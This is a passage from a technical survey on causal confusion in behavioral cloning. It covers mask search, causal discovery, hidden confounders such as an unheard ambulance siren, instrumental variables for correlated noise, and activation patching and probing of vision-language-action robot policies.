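In the confounded version of MountainCar, the policy receives the car's position, its velocity and the previous action, so there are eight masks. The returns below are invented. They assume that the car loses one point per time step and that an episode ends after 200 steps, so −200 means the car never reached the top.

| Position | Velocity | Previous action | Invented return | Fitted score |
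|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −200 | −195 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −200 | −185 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −200 | −215 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −200 | −205 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −130 | −135 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −170 | −155 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −110 | −125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −150 | −145 |

When every mask has one result, each factor's weight is the average return with the factor minus the average return without it. The four masks that include the previous action average −180 and the other four average −160, so the previous action's weight is −20. The same calculation gives +10 for position and +60 for velocity, and b is −195. The search therefore returns the mask that includes position and velocity and excludes the previous action.

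The temperature τ affects which variables the search keeps testing. With these weights and τ = 20, the next mask would have a 95% chance of including velocity, 62% for position and 27% for the previous action. With τ = 1, the previous action would almost never appear again. A true cause with a few unlucky early episodes could disappear in the same way, so τ should be roughly as large as the differences in return between masks.

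A developer could run all eight masks here, but with 30 factors the linear score becomes necessary. That score can be wrong when factors interact. Suppose that when velocity is hidden, the previous action raises the return from −200 to −140, because it gives some evidence of which way the car is moving. When velocity is visible, it lowers the return from −110 to −130. Its average effect is then +20, so the regression would keep it. The search partly corrects this, because it increasingly draws masks that include velocity, and with those masks the previous action lowers the return. A developer can also check the final mask by switching one factor at a time and running more episodes.

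### Results in control tasks and games

De Haan and colleagues tested the search on the five tasks to which they had added the previous action as a cue. In MountainCar and Hopper, searching by policy execution took tens of episodes to approach the reward of policies trained without the cue. They confirmed that the chosen masks kept the true causes and left out the previous action.

For comparison, they trained GAIL on Hopper. GAIL is an adversarial form of imitation learning that adjusts the policy during rollouts until a second network can't tell its behavior from the expert's. GAIL reached a similar reward but needed about 1,500 episodes. The planted cue didn't significantly change GAIL's training curves, so the search's advantage was that it needed far fewer rollouts.

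They also ran the mask-trained network with nothing masked. It did better than ordinary cloning in both tasks but clearly worse than it did with the chosen mask, so hiding random inputs during training accounts for only part of the improvement.

Expert queries also found the correct masks in MountainCar and Hopper, but the final rewards were lower than with policy execution. Expert queries required far fewer answers than DAgger. In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the expert labels states that the policy reaches, and training continues on those labels. DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

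Expert queries did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for instance, a wrong move may do no harm while the ball is far away but lose the point when the ball arrives. A measure of agreement weights both mistakes equally.

The games posed another problem, because an image doesn't come as a list of factors. De Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Its training encourages each number to describe a separate aspect of the image. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Policy execution improved the reward in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the reward matched that of a policy trained on compressed images without the planted digit, although compression itself had lowered that policy's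 reward somewhat.

In Pong, replacing the excluded numbers with random values and turning the result back into images showed what the search had excluded. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the digit changed or became unreadable. Doing the same with a random mask of equal size changed the ball and paddles too. A developer can use this check on any compressed image to see whether a mask has removed something important.

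### What happens when the factors are mixed

The search can exclude a cue only if some factor contains the cue and nothing else important. De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs. Each new input mixed position, velocity and the previous action, so no mask could hide the previous action without also hiding part of the other two.

| Search | Reward, separate factors | Reward, mixed factors |
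|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of policy execution | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Mixing the factors lowered the reward in both cases. No spread is reported for these figures, so the 8-point difference is weaker evidence than the 25-point difference.

The separation itself may fail with images. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, reimplemented the method for 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. Before any search, the mask-trained policies had a median score of 36.2%, compared with 44.1% for ordinary cloning, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Adding 100 episodes of search in six of the games improved the scores only slightly.

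Park, Seo and colleagues attribute the weak results to how hard it is to separate factors in images. At first, policies using the compressed images couldn't predict the expert's actions better than chance, so the β-VAE had to be trained to predict actions as well as to reconstruct the image. In the original games, without the planted digit, the mask-trained policies again did worse than ordinary cloning, with a median score of 36.8% compared with 46.7%. The planted digit therefore can't be the only cause of the lower scores, and compression or masking had probably removed information that the policies needed.

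The study didn't repeat the original experiment exactly, since its policies received one frame instead of two and its demonstrations came from a different kind of expert. Still, a developer should first check how well a policy plays from the compressed images with no cue planted. If that policy fails, the search can't produce a good one.

### Why recordings alone do not settle the question

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which variables affect which others. If it could find the expert's true causes in the existing recordings, it would take much less effort than rollouts. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes one common approach, which is to test which variables are independent and then look for a causal graph that would produce the same pattern of independence.

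For a cloned policy, the test would be whether a factor still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The brake light would add no information, because the previous action determines whether it is on. A pedestrian who has just stepped into the road would improve the prediction, because the pedestrian wasn't in the road in the previous state.

The test assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the causal graph. De Haan and colleagues show that this assumption fails in MountainCar. They measured how much information each factor carries about the expert's action, first on its own and then with the past known.

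| Factor | Information about the action | Information once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second true cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

All three factors look useful in the first column and almost useless in the second. The simulator computes the new position and velocity exactly from the previous state and action, so they add no information once those are known. Under this test, neither would count as a cause, even though the expert acts on both.

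*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the general form of the problem. Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is an exact function of X. The PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, then removes the true arrow from Y to Z. It also finds no arrow from X to Z, so Z appears to have no cause.

This failure mainly makes the test miss true causes. On a real road, pedestrians and other drivers do things that the previous state doesn't determine, so the test could still detect some causes. It would miss anything that stays fixed or changes predictably. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a robot's goal, which stays constant throughout a run and clearly affects what the expert does.

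Even when faithfulness holds, several graphs can imply the same independences, as *From Statistical to Causal Learning* points out. This is less of a problem here, because an observation comes before the action and so can't be its effect. The developer only has to find out whether there is an arrow between them, not which way it points.

### Learning a mask during ordinary training

*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) proposes learning a mask from the demonstrations alone, with no rollouts or expert queries. The network multiplies the list of factors by a table of weights before passing it to the policy. The weights in each row add up to one, so giving more weight to one factor leaves less for the others. Ordinary behavioral cloning trains the weights and the policy together.

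Parekh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick, push or rotate one object among several others. The factors included bounding boxes around the objects, which gave the network fairly separate inputs. The learned weights favored the robot and the target object, and the policies generally did better than the alternatives. But when the table and lighting were changed, every policy's success fell by at least 45%. They suggest that their method suffered because it still gave small weights to general image features that changed with the scene.

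These tests provide little evidence about causal confusion, because the positions of the other objects were random in the demonstrations and so didn't predict the expert's action. A brake light does predict it, so training would lead the network to give the light a high weight. Park, Seo and colleagues make the same objection to methods that discard task-irrelevant information, because a spurious cue is statistically relevant. Parekh and colleagues themselves warn that accidental correlations in small datasets can lead the mask to include irrelevant features.

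### Varying only the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses neither rewards nor expert queries. It does need new demonstrations in which the developer chooses the starting state at random, for example by placing a robot arm at random joint angles before the expert takes over.

The first time step is useful because it has no recorded past. Later in a run, almost all variables correlate with each other through earlier states and actions. At the start, the only common influence on them is whatever set up the run, and drawing the initial state at random removes that influence.

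The method keeps an observed factor if at least one variable in the starting state passes two tests:

- The starting variable is statistically related to the observed factor at the first step.
- The same variable is statistically related to at least one of the expert's actions in the next H steps, where H is how long the expert may take to react.

If no starting variable passes both tests, the method masks the factor. In a cart-and-pole task, the pole's starting angle affects both the pole's position in the image and the force the expert applies, so the method keeps the position. The color of a square that displays the previous action is unrelated to any starting variable, so the method masks it.

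The tests use Hoeffding's D, a statistic that can detect relationships of any shape, including curved ones. They don't check whether a relationship remains once the past is known, so they don't fail when motion follows exactly from the past, as the tests in MountainCar did.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method never masks a true cause. They also prove that randomising the starting state never makes the method miss a spurious factor it would otherwise have masked, and that in some systems it allows the method to mask more of them. The proofs need several assumptions:

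- The causal graph stays the same over time.
- The expert reacts only to observations that come from the system's underlying state.
- The expert reacts within H steps.
- The probabilities are continuous, and the original system satisfies faithfulness.

The guarantee doesn't work in the other direction, because the method can keep a spurious cue, such as speed. Speed is part of the starting state and affects what the expert does, so the method would keep it even if the cloned policy uses it to copy the previous action.

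Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on images of two simulated systems, using 1,000 expert runs for the cart and pole and 2,000 for Reacher, a two-jointed arm. A colored square or a moving dot displayed the previous action. The first step had no previous action, so they displayed a random one, which made the cue unrelated to the starting state. The masked policy did much better than ordinary cloning in both tasks. It performed almost as well as a policy trained with the cue covered by hand in the cart task, but a gap remained in Reacher. They think this is probably because their β-VAE hadn't fully separated the factors.

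A developer also needs to know the true starting state, which is easy in a simulator but harder for a car in traffic.

### Causal-ACT and masks with thousands of entries

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the search to a larger robot policy. They start from the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of actions at once, and randomly mask its image features during training. They then run the policy for 50 rounds to choose a mask. They call the result Causal-ACT.

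The task was to pick up a red cube with one simulated arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes always stood in the same places during training and were absent from the main test. Each success rate averages three training runs with 50 episodes each.

| Policy | Success with the six cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 89% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, mask from the search | 96% | 82% |
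| Causal-ACT, random mask | not reported | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | not reported | 2% |
| ACT, trained with one to six cubes that varied in color and position | not reported | 91% |

The search clearly improved performance, but this is weak evidence that it found the true causes. The image features form a grid of 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, so there are 2^153,600 possible masks. Even the linear score has 153,601 unknowns, so many different sets of weights would fit the returns from 50 episodes equally well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trying every mask is impossible and call for a more efficient way to choose which masks to try.

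The success rate with nothing masked is 2% because the network was never trained on a complete set of features. With so many features, a random mask hides very close to half of them every time. Chen and colleagues also suggest lack of training as a cause. In MountainCar, by contrast, one mask in eight hides nothing.

Chen and colleagues argue that the features don't need to be separate. They prove that the rule from the true causes to the expert's action is uniquely defined even if the features affect one another, because the action doesn't cause itself within a time step. But the proof doesn't show that a search will find those causes. For example, if one feature combines the red cube with another cube, a mask can only keep both or hide both.

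The comparison also depends on whether the other cubes were present during the 50 search rounds, which the description of the search doesn't specify. If they were absent, the search had information about the test scene that ordinary ACT never received. A more direct test would be to move one of the other cubes and check whether the planned action changes.

### Making the search small enough

For a large policy, a developer can mask whole inputs instead of individual image features. A driving policy might have ten groups of inputs, such as speed, past positions, route points, each camera and each type of detected object. That gives 1,024 possible masks and only 11 numbers to fit.

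If each group is present in half of 200 test episodes, the developer can compare 100 episodes with the group and 100 without it. For success rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an effect of 20 points would stand out. The same 200 episodes provide this comparison for all ten groups.

Hiding half of the inputs may make the policy fail every time, and then the returns contain no information. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping obviously necessary inputs, such as the front camera, and hiding only one or two of the others at a time. But if the front camera is never hidden, the search can't detect a spurious cue within its image, such as a dashboard light, unless the developer divides the image into separate regions or objects.

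## When the expert acted on something the policy cannot see

Removing inputs, by hand or by search, helps only if the true cause is among the inputs that remain. Suppose a driver approaching a junction brakes after hearing the siren of an ambulance hidden behind a building. The recordings contain camera images and pedal positions but no sound. The ambulance is a hidden confounder because it is absent from the recordings but affects both the driver's braking and the danger of driving on.

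Suppose a siren sounds on 10% of approaches, and the driver brakes on exactly those. If the images look the same with or without a siren, the most accurate policy never brakes. It matches the driver on 90% of approaches but misses every ambulance. A policy that samples its action would brake on a random 10% of approaches, and so for only 10% of ambulances. More recordings of the same kind would not change either result.

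### Recognising a hidden cause

Held-out error usually stays high when the policy is missing information, but a spurious cue can hide this sign. If the policy also receives the car's speed, it can use it to copy the driver's previous action, so held-out error drops and the fault looks like an ordinary copycat problem. Two changes to the inputs can distinguish missing information from an ordinary copycat problem.

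| Change | If the driver braked for a visible pedestrian | If the driver braked for a siren |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the speed input | The car brakes more reliably in rollouts | The car still doesn't brake for the ambulance |
| Then add a microphone | Little changes | Held-out error falls and the car brakes |

The second change requires new recordings with sound. An easier first check is to find nearly identical images in which the driver sometimes braked and sometimes didn't, as in the test for several valid actions, and ask the driver what was different. If driving on would have been wrong in some of those cases, the driver probably used information that the cameras didn't record.

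### When imitation is still possible

A policy can sometimes match an expert without the expert's information. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, call the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert in every world consistent with the causal graph. The developer can check this as follows:

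1. Draw the causal graph, including the hidden variables and the outcome.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the expert's action.
3. Look for a set of policy inputs that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the performance is imitable if and only if such a set of inputs exists. If it does, the policy should copy p(action | those inputs).

In the siren example, deleting the arrow from braking to the outcome leaves the path braking ← siren ← ambulance → outcome. The front camera shows nothing on that path, so the test fails. A side camera that showed the ambulance would block the path, because the siren adds no information about the danger once the ambulance is in view. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) give a similar example with car horns in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. A policy that can see all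 the surrounding cars achieves the driver's full reward of 1 without hearing anything, but without the side view no policy can exceed 0.5.

Some hidden causes of the expert's actions are harmless. If the driver also slows down whenever a phone rings, the ringing affects the braking but not the danger, so a policy that slows down equally often but at random produces the same distribution of outcomes.

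Adding an input can also make imitation worse. In a highway simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the expert driver reacted to the tail light of the car ahead, but the recordings omitted that light. A car in the left lane braked in response to the same light and to the weather, which also affected the outcome. When the left car brakes with no tail light showing, bad weather is the more likely explanation, so including the left car's braking creates a link between the expert's reaction and the weather. A policy that used only the front car's speed almost exactly matched the expert's outcomes, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions (0 means identical). Adding the left car's braking raised the distance to 0.2937.

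Failing the test means imitation fails in at least one world consistent with the graph, but that may not be the developer's world. Failing also doesn't rule out safe driving. A policy that slows down at every blind junction can stop for ambulances, even though it isn't imitating the driver.

### Several decisions in a row

Suppose the driver lifts off the accelerator on hearing the siren, then brakes when the ambulance comes into view. A policy with only cameras can't copy the first decision, but it can copy the second. If the second alone determines whether the car stops in time, the sequence as a whole is still imitable.

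Kumor and colleagues extend the test to such cases by checking the decisions from last to first, each time assuming that the policy already makes the later ones. In this example, the policy must use the image to decide when to brake and ignore the car's speed, because the speed now reflects the policy's own failure to slow down earlier.

They tested a case of this kind on 10,000 randomly generated models. When they chose the policy's inputs by their method, its reward differed from the expert's by 0.04% on average, compared with 0.26% when the policy used every available input. Both differences are small, but the random models were not designed so that mistakes would lower the reward much. In an example they built to do that, the reward fell from 1 to 0.5.

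These tests require the developer to supply the causal graph. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the theory to graphs in which some arrows disappear under known conditions, as when a driver ignores sirens while parked. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, report that existing algorithms perform poorly on long tasks with many inputs, where finding the right inputs becomes impractical. They propose two algorithms that combine the theory with more recent imitation methods.

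### Past actions as evidence of a siren

A policy that receives its own past actions as input can treat them as if they were the expert's, as the learner choosing between two boxes did. Suppose a siren is present on 10% of approaches, and the driver brakes on 90% of approaches with a siren and 2% of those without. An observer who sees the driver brake should raise the probability of a siren from 10% to about 83%, which is 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02).

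If the policy itself happens to brake, the probability of a siren should stay at 10%, but the policy will tend to act as if it were 83% and keep braking on an empty road. If it happens not to brake, it will act as if the probability were about 1%.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If o is what the camera shows after the braking, the two calculations are:

- p(siren | brake, o) ∝ p(siren) × p(brake | siren) × p(o | siren, brake)
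- p(siren | do(brake), o) ∝ p(siren) × p(o | siren, brake)

The second is correct for the policy's own actions. It omits p(brake | siren), because the policy didn't brake in response to a siren, but it still uses whatever the camera shows afterwards. The error disappears if the images reveal the hidden cause, because the past action then adds no information about it.

### Noise that persists over time

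Recorded actions can also contain disturbances that the expert never reacted to. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car with sticky brakes. If the driver in the siren example had such a car, some braking would carry over from one step to the next. This braking would both slow the car and add to the next recorded action, creating a spurious correlation between speed and braking.

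In the invented data below, the driver's rule is to brake by half the car's excess speed. The noise changes both the speed and the recorded braking.

| Speed one step earlier | Noise in the braking | Excess speed now | Recorded braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Low | −0.5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| High | +0.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| High | −0.5 | 5 | 2.0 |

Cloning would fit a straight line to these rows with a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the cloned policy would brake too weakly at high speed.

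One can recover the right slope with an instrument, which is a variable that changes the input, is independent of the noise, and affects the action only through the input. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of fuel costs, which affect airline ticket sales only by changing the ticket price. For the car, the earlier speed can serve as the instrument. The two rows with a low earlier speed average an excess speed of 2 and braking of 1, and the other two rows average 4 and 2. The slope between these averages is 0.5, which is the driver's true rule.

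The general condition is E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0, where s is the state, a is the recorded action and π is the policy. In words, the policy's errors must average zero for every earlier state. One method from Swamy and colleagues, DoubIL, uses a simulator to find such a policy:

1. Clone a first policy from the recordings, noise included.
2. Starting from each recorded state, run this policy in the simulator to generate possible next states. Their noise is unrelated to the noise in the recorded next action.
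3. Train a second policy so that its average action over these simulated states matches the average recorded action that followed the same earlier state.

The averaging in step 3 is essential. The published pseudocode instead pairs individual simulated states with individual recorded actions, which would give a slope of 0.25 again in the example above. In simulated control tasks, DoubIL and a version that needs no simulator both did better than cloning.

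The method can also test for hidden noise. With enough data, the cloned policy's action minus the corrected policy's action in a given state equals the average noise in that state. In the example, at an excess speed of 5, the cloned policy brakes by 2.0 and the corrected policy by 2.5. The difference of −0.5 equals the noise in that row.

The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and dies out after a known number of steps, so that an earlier state is independent of it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) tested the effect of getting that number wrong. In a simulated running task where the noise lasted 10 steps, the paper's own method earned a reward of 0.72 when set to 10 steps, 0.69 when set to 6 and 0.35 when set to 5. Recordings generally can't confirm the number, and choosing one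 that is too large weakens the instrument, because a state from long ago is a poor predictor of the current one.

Instrumental variables remove noise, but they can't supply information the policy lacks, such as the siren the expert heard. Shao and colleagues handle both problems by giving the policy its history, from which it can infer some of what the expert knew. Their bound on the lost reward still includes a term for whatever the policy can't infer from that history, and more data doesn't reduce that term.

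### Evidence from driving data

*Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (Ruan and Di, 2022) proposes *SeqCIL*, a method that uses a causal graph to choose the policy's inputs. The graph includes vehicle lights and slippery roads, which the recordings omit. Based on this graph, Ruan and Di give the policy the previous state and action as well as the current state. They trained the policies with GAIL, the adversarial method that uses rollouts, and tested them on simulated car-following and on recordings from US Highway 101. The last two columns give the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's actions and the human drivers', so lower is better.

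| Policy | Car-following reward (expert = 1) | Highway acceleration | Highway turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.281 | 0.677 | 0.174 |
| GAIL, current state only | 0.196 | 0.412 | 0.872 |
| SeqCIL | 0.892 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| GAIL with three steps | 0.592 | 0.291 | 0.084 |
| GAIL with a recurrent memory | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.313 |

SeqCIL did best in every column, and longer histories did not improve on it. The previous action was useful here, although it is often a spurious cue. Training in rollouts may have prevented the policy from just copying it.

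The results don't establish that the causal graph was responsible. Two successive states show whether the car ahead is slowing down, which is much of the information its brake light would have given. The car-following reward also penalises jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which a policy can control better if it knows its previous acceleration. The graph also has no direct arrow from the lights to the reward, so SeqCIL addresses an easier problem than the one the siren poses.

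### Experts that see more than the policy

Training in a simulator often creates this problem by design. Many CARLA policies, such as the one in Learning by Cheating, imitate an expert program that reads the simulator's internal data. The expert can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and the policy is then trained to copy an action that nothing in its images explains.

Nguyen and colleagues modified such an expert to ignore road users and traffic lights outside the policy's camera view. The modified expert also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and it left wider margins when turning across traffic because the policy can't measure other vehicles' speeds as precisely as the expert can. The researchers then trained the same policy design on equal amounts of data from the original and modified experts.

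| Demonstrations from | Driving score, long routes | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Restricted expert | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |

The policy's score on long routes rose by about half, although both experts scored 73 on those routes. A plausible reason is that the expert's information matched the policy's more closely, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the restricted view from that of more cautious driving.

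### Remedies that remain

The most direct remedy is to add the missing sensor. For the siren, this means adding a microphone and recording new demonstrations with sound. When Nguyen and colleagues added radar to a later camera-only policy, its score on long routes rose from 43 to 52. Radar measures the speeds of other vehicles, which the expert had read from the simulator.

If the sensor is too expensive, the developer can instead restrict what the expert perceives. A human driver in a simulator could drive with the sound off, using only the policy's camera views, and would probably approach blind junctions more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrators, and their own version needed tuning for the driving task.

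Querying the expert during rollouts, as DAgger does, corrects self-delusion, because the expert doesn't treat the policy's braking as evidence of a siren. But the policy still doesn't receive the sound, and an expert who can hear it will give different answers for identical images. The expert should therefore answer from the policy's inputs alone.

The remaining option is to limit where or when the policy operates. The developer could keep it to routes with a clear view at every junction, or install a separate siren detector that slows the car or hands control to a person. The detector also needs a microphone, but the policy would not need new demonstrations.

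## Looking inside the network for the cue's effect

Changing the input can show that a policy relies on a cue, but not how the cue influences the action inside the network. To find that out, a developer examines activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. The answer can affect the repair. If the cue takes effect in an early layer and later layers can correct its effect, strengthening that correction may work better than removing the cue from the images.

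Most of this research concerns VLAs. In many of them, a smaller network called the action expert turns the vision-language model's output into movements. Both networks process tokens, each representing an image patch, a piece of the instruction or one step of the planned movement. A mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from other tokens.

### Saliency maps, attention maps and probes

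A saliency map uses the network's gradient to mark the pixels where a small change would most alter the policy's output. If a map for the car that copies its brake light highlights the dashboard, the light is an obvious candidate for an input test. A map that leaves the dashboard dark is weaker evidence, because the gradient can miss a cue the policy depends on. Suppose the policy brakes fully when the light's brightness is above 0.5 and not at all when it is below. With the light fully on, dimming it slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the dashboard looks irrelevant, even though switching the light off would release the brake.

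Attention measures how heavily each token draws on the others. Gerigk and colleagues tested whether reducing attention to the images would stop policies from following the camera viewpoint. During training, they added a penalty equal to the average attention from action tokens to image tokens. In crossed tests, the penalty reduced how often one SmolVLA version followed the viewpoint from 45% of episodes to 0%. But π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of episodes and completed the instructed task in only 3%, while π0.5 followed the viewpoint in 79% and completed the task in 0%.

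One likely reason is that a small attention weight can carry enough information to choose between two tasks. Another is that the vision-language model mixes images and text before the action tokens attend to them, so a text token may already contain information about the viewpoint. Grant and colleagues found mixing in the other direction in X-VLA, where information from the instruction spreads into the image tokens.

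Gerigk and colleagues also measured how much the action tokens' activations changed when the instruction changed but the image stayed the same, and when the cue changed but the instruction stayed the same. Language share is the first change divided by the sum of the two. With the attention penalty, language share rose above 90% in every policy they tested, including the two that still mostly followed the viewpoint. A high language share therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy follows its instructions.

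A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Grant and colleagues trained a linear probe that identified the kind of prompt π0.5 had received with 99.3% accuracy. Yet in the tests with changed instructions, π0.5 usually carried out a task even when told not to, although it did much worse with no instruction at all. The information is therefore present in the activations, but later layers may use only part of it.

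The same problem affects probes for a spurious cue. After Gerigk and colleagues retrained policies so that most no longer followed the cue, linear probes could still decode the task from the image features. In the brake-light car example, a probe for the light would probably succeed on any policy whose input includes the dashboard, even one that brakes only for pedestrians.

### Activation patching

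To test whether a policy uses the information, a developer has to change the activations. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run of the network into another:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the suspected cue, such as the same road with the brake light on and off. Call the first clean and the second corrupted.
2. Run the policy on both and store the activations.
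3. Run it again on the corrupted input, but replace the activation at one place in the network with the one from the clean run.
4. Measure how much the output changes.

In symbols, the effect of patching layer ℓ is

effect(ℓ) = M(a_ℓ ← a_ℓ^clean) − M(a_ℓ^corrupt)

where a_ℓ is the activation at that layer and M is a number calculated from the output, such as how hard the car brakes. Dividing the effect by the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs gives the share of the difference that the patch restores.

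In an example with invented numbers, a pedestrian is in the road, and the policy brakes at 0.90 with the light on and at 0.10 with it off.

| Activation copied from the run with the light on | Braking | Difference restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0% |
| Dashboard region, layer 3 | 0.86 | 95% |
| Pedestrian region, layer 3 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Dashboard region, layer 10 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Action token, layer 10 | 0.82 | 90% |

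At layer 3, the information that controls the brake is still in the dashboard region. By layer 10, most of it has moved to the action token. A probe at layer 10 might still find the light in the dashboard region, but patching shows that this copy has little effect on the brake.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that the restored share can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, because a patch can push the output the wrong way or too far. It also warns that a patch may carry other variables that changed along with the cue, or create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself. Using inputs that differ only in the cue helps with the first problem, and patching unrelated activations as a control helps with the second. The book also warns that several parts of the network may produce the same behavior, in which case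 patching one of them understates its role.

### A faster approximation and where it fails

Activation patching needs a separate run for every place that the developer tests. In π0.5, the action expert has 18 layers and plans 50 steps at a time, so testing each combination of layer and step takes 900 extra runs for a single pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

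effect(ℓ) ≈ (a_ℓ^clean − a_ℓ^corrupt) · ∇M

The gradient ∇M describes how M responds to small changes in the corrupted activation. The formula assumes that M responds at the same rate all the way to the clean activation, which can be badly wrong. Suppose M = max(0, a − 1), with a = 0 in the corrupted run and a = 3 in the clean one. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

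Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions such as "left" for "right", the names of absent objects, and empty instructions. They then measured how patching each layer of the action-generating network changed the error in predicting the recorded action.

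| Agreement between the two methods | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the effects | 0.946 | 0.089 |
| Correlation of their rank order | 0.972 | 0.097 |

Attribution patching is therefore a good substitute for activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but close to useless in π0.5. The two methods disagreed most on reversed directions in π0.5. At four layers, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found strongly negative effects, down to −0.35. In the activation patching formula, a negative value means that restoring the correct activation reduced the error. A developer who relied on attribution patching would have concluded that these layers hardly use direction words.

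Leaving out the reversed directions raised π0.5's rank correlation only to 0.251, so they don't fully explain the failure. Before using the approximation on a new policy, a developer should check it against activation patching at a sample of layers, including some where the estimated effect is near zero.

Wulff and Cangelosi also compared the overall pattern of activations with and without each change to the instruction. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction barely changed this pattern but had some of the largest effects on the output. So neither the size of an internal change nor how easily it can be read from the activations reliably predicts its effect on the output.

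Their measurements show that language affects the predicted action, but not that the policies respond to it correctly. They always compared the prediction with the original demonstration, even when the altered instruction called for a different movement, and they ran no rollouts.

### Estimating the shortcut rate without rollouts

Crossed tests measure the shortcut rate directly, but they require rollouts. Gerigk and colleagues propose a cheaper estimate called the action margin, which a developer can calculate from the demonstrations:

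1. Run the policy on the first image of every demonstration, with the matching instruction. For each of the two tasks, average the action tokens' final-layer activations.
2. Pair images from one task with the instruction for the other, and record the same activations. Call the result h.
3. Calculate whether h is closer to the average for the instructed task or to the average for the task that went with the cue.

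The margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

where c_task is the average for the instructed task, c_cue is the average for the task that went with the cue, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of activations. The margin runs from −1 to 1. If h is 8 units from c_task and 3 from c_cue, and these averages are 10 units apart, m is (8 − 3) / 10 = 0.5, which suggests that the policy will follow the cue.

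All the activations come from the start of a task and are computed with the same random noise, so differences in progress or noise don't affect the margin.

Gerigk and colleagues calculated the margin for seven policies, each trained with small, medium and large differences between the two camera viewpoints. Across these 21 settings, the margin had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. Tau-b is 1 if two quantities rank the settings identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

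The vision-language model's general ability was a worse predictor of the policy's behavior. One SmolVLA variant used Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark results of the vision-language models compared, but the variant had a high shortcut rate and rarely succeeded.

The 21 settings have limited variety because they all use the same two tasks and the same kind of cue, and five of the seven policies are versions of SmolVLA. The margin also can't predict success, since a policy can head for the right object and miss it. It is most useful for narrowing many trained versions of a policy to the few that look best, which can then be given crossed tests.

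### Finding where the cue enters

The margin can also show which layers move a policy towards the cue. Gerigk and colleagues used a method called attention knockout, which blocks the action tokens from attending to one source of information at one layer. The source can be the images, the instruction, the robot's joint readings or the other action tokens. They then calculated

Δm = m_full − m_knockout

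If the margin is 0.5 normally and 0.2 with the images blocked, Δm is 0.3, so attention to the images at that layer was moving the policy towards the cue. A negative Δm means attention to the blocked source was moving the policy towards the instructed task.

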